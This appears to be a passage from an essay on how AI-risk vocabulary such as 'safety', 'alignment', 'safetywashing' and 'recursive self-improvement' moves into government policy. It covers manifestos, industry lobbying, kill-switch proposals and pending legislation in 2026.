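*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats these camps separately, comparing one manifesto each from MIRI, Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. It finds that each manifesto describes a feared or hoped-for future as almost inevitable unless people accept its remedy. MIRI predicts extinction, Andreessen predicts abundance if governments stay out of the way, and DAIR predicts that AI will deepen existing injustice. The study criticises Gebru's side as well as the AI-risk community. It recommends judging policies by their practical results and revising them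 as evidence arrives.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see traces of these ideas in policy, such as Biden's compute threshold, the British institute's interest in loss of control, and Trump's talk of an AI race. But one text can't represent a whole movement, and a resemblance between a manifesto and a law doesn't show that one influenced the other. They acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Part of the answer is already known for Biden's order, which RAND helped prepare.

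The charge that risk language served industry is stronger when it concerns policy measures, because the companies acted as their interests would predict. Under the September accord, they were asked to make only voluntary promises, which suited them, and they had spent millions of dollars trying to influence regulation. Hindustan Times also reported that OpenAI and others had publicly welcomed oversight while sometimes warning in private against rules they thought too burdensome.

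Yet the companies wouldn't disagree so much about the language if it mainly served them. At the end of November, Dario Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself and said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that others in the industry attacked the proposal immediately. Amodei's motives may be mixed, since a limit on everyone could help a company that is already ahead, but the delay is a sacrifice. Company interest therefore explains Anthropic's delay less well than it explains Nvidia's lobbying.

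### The complaint from inside

Some people in the AI-risk community have the opposite complaint, that outsiders adopted the words and stripped them of their meaning. Yudkowsky was so dissatisfied with what "AI safety" and "alignment" had come to mean that he began writing about "AI notkilleveryoneism", a term companies were unlikely to adopt. In 2022 Adam Scholl wrote a LessWrong post about "safetywashing", in which a company describes ordinary work as safety research to improve its reputation. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere tested a version of this complaint in 2024. They found that scores on many supposed safety benchmarks rose almost automatically as models became more capable, so a company could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

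The US government's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI is the plainest example of a term losing its original meaning, and the accord's use of "alignment" without a definition is nearly as plain. But the British institute dropped "safety" from its name and kept its work on loss of control, so dropping a word doesn't always mean dropping the policy.

The alarm of September 2026 also owed little to specialist terms. Coxon and Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone, and politicians who had never read Bostrom understood them. In the following weeks, the demand for an off switch spread in the same plain language but became narrower. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere, while the Kill Switch Act would let officials stop particular companies' systems. A supporter of both could reasonably call the bill a start, but it would not stop the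 race that MIRI fears.

"Recursive self-improvement" has so far kept its meaning. By December it had appeared in a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a bill that Representative Ro Khanna was planning, and Trahan's proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act, each time referring to AI systems that help build better ones. Trahan would require developers to disclose such work and submit it to audits. She published a summary of her changes on 19 November, but a week later there was still no bill text and therefore no legal definition.
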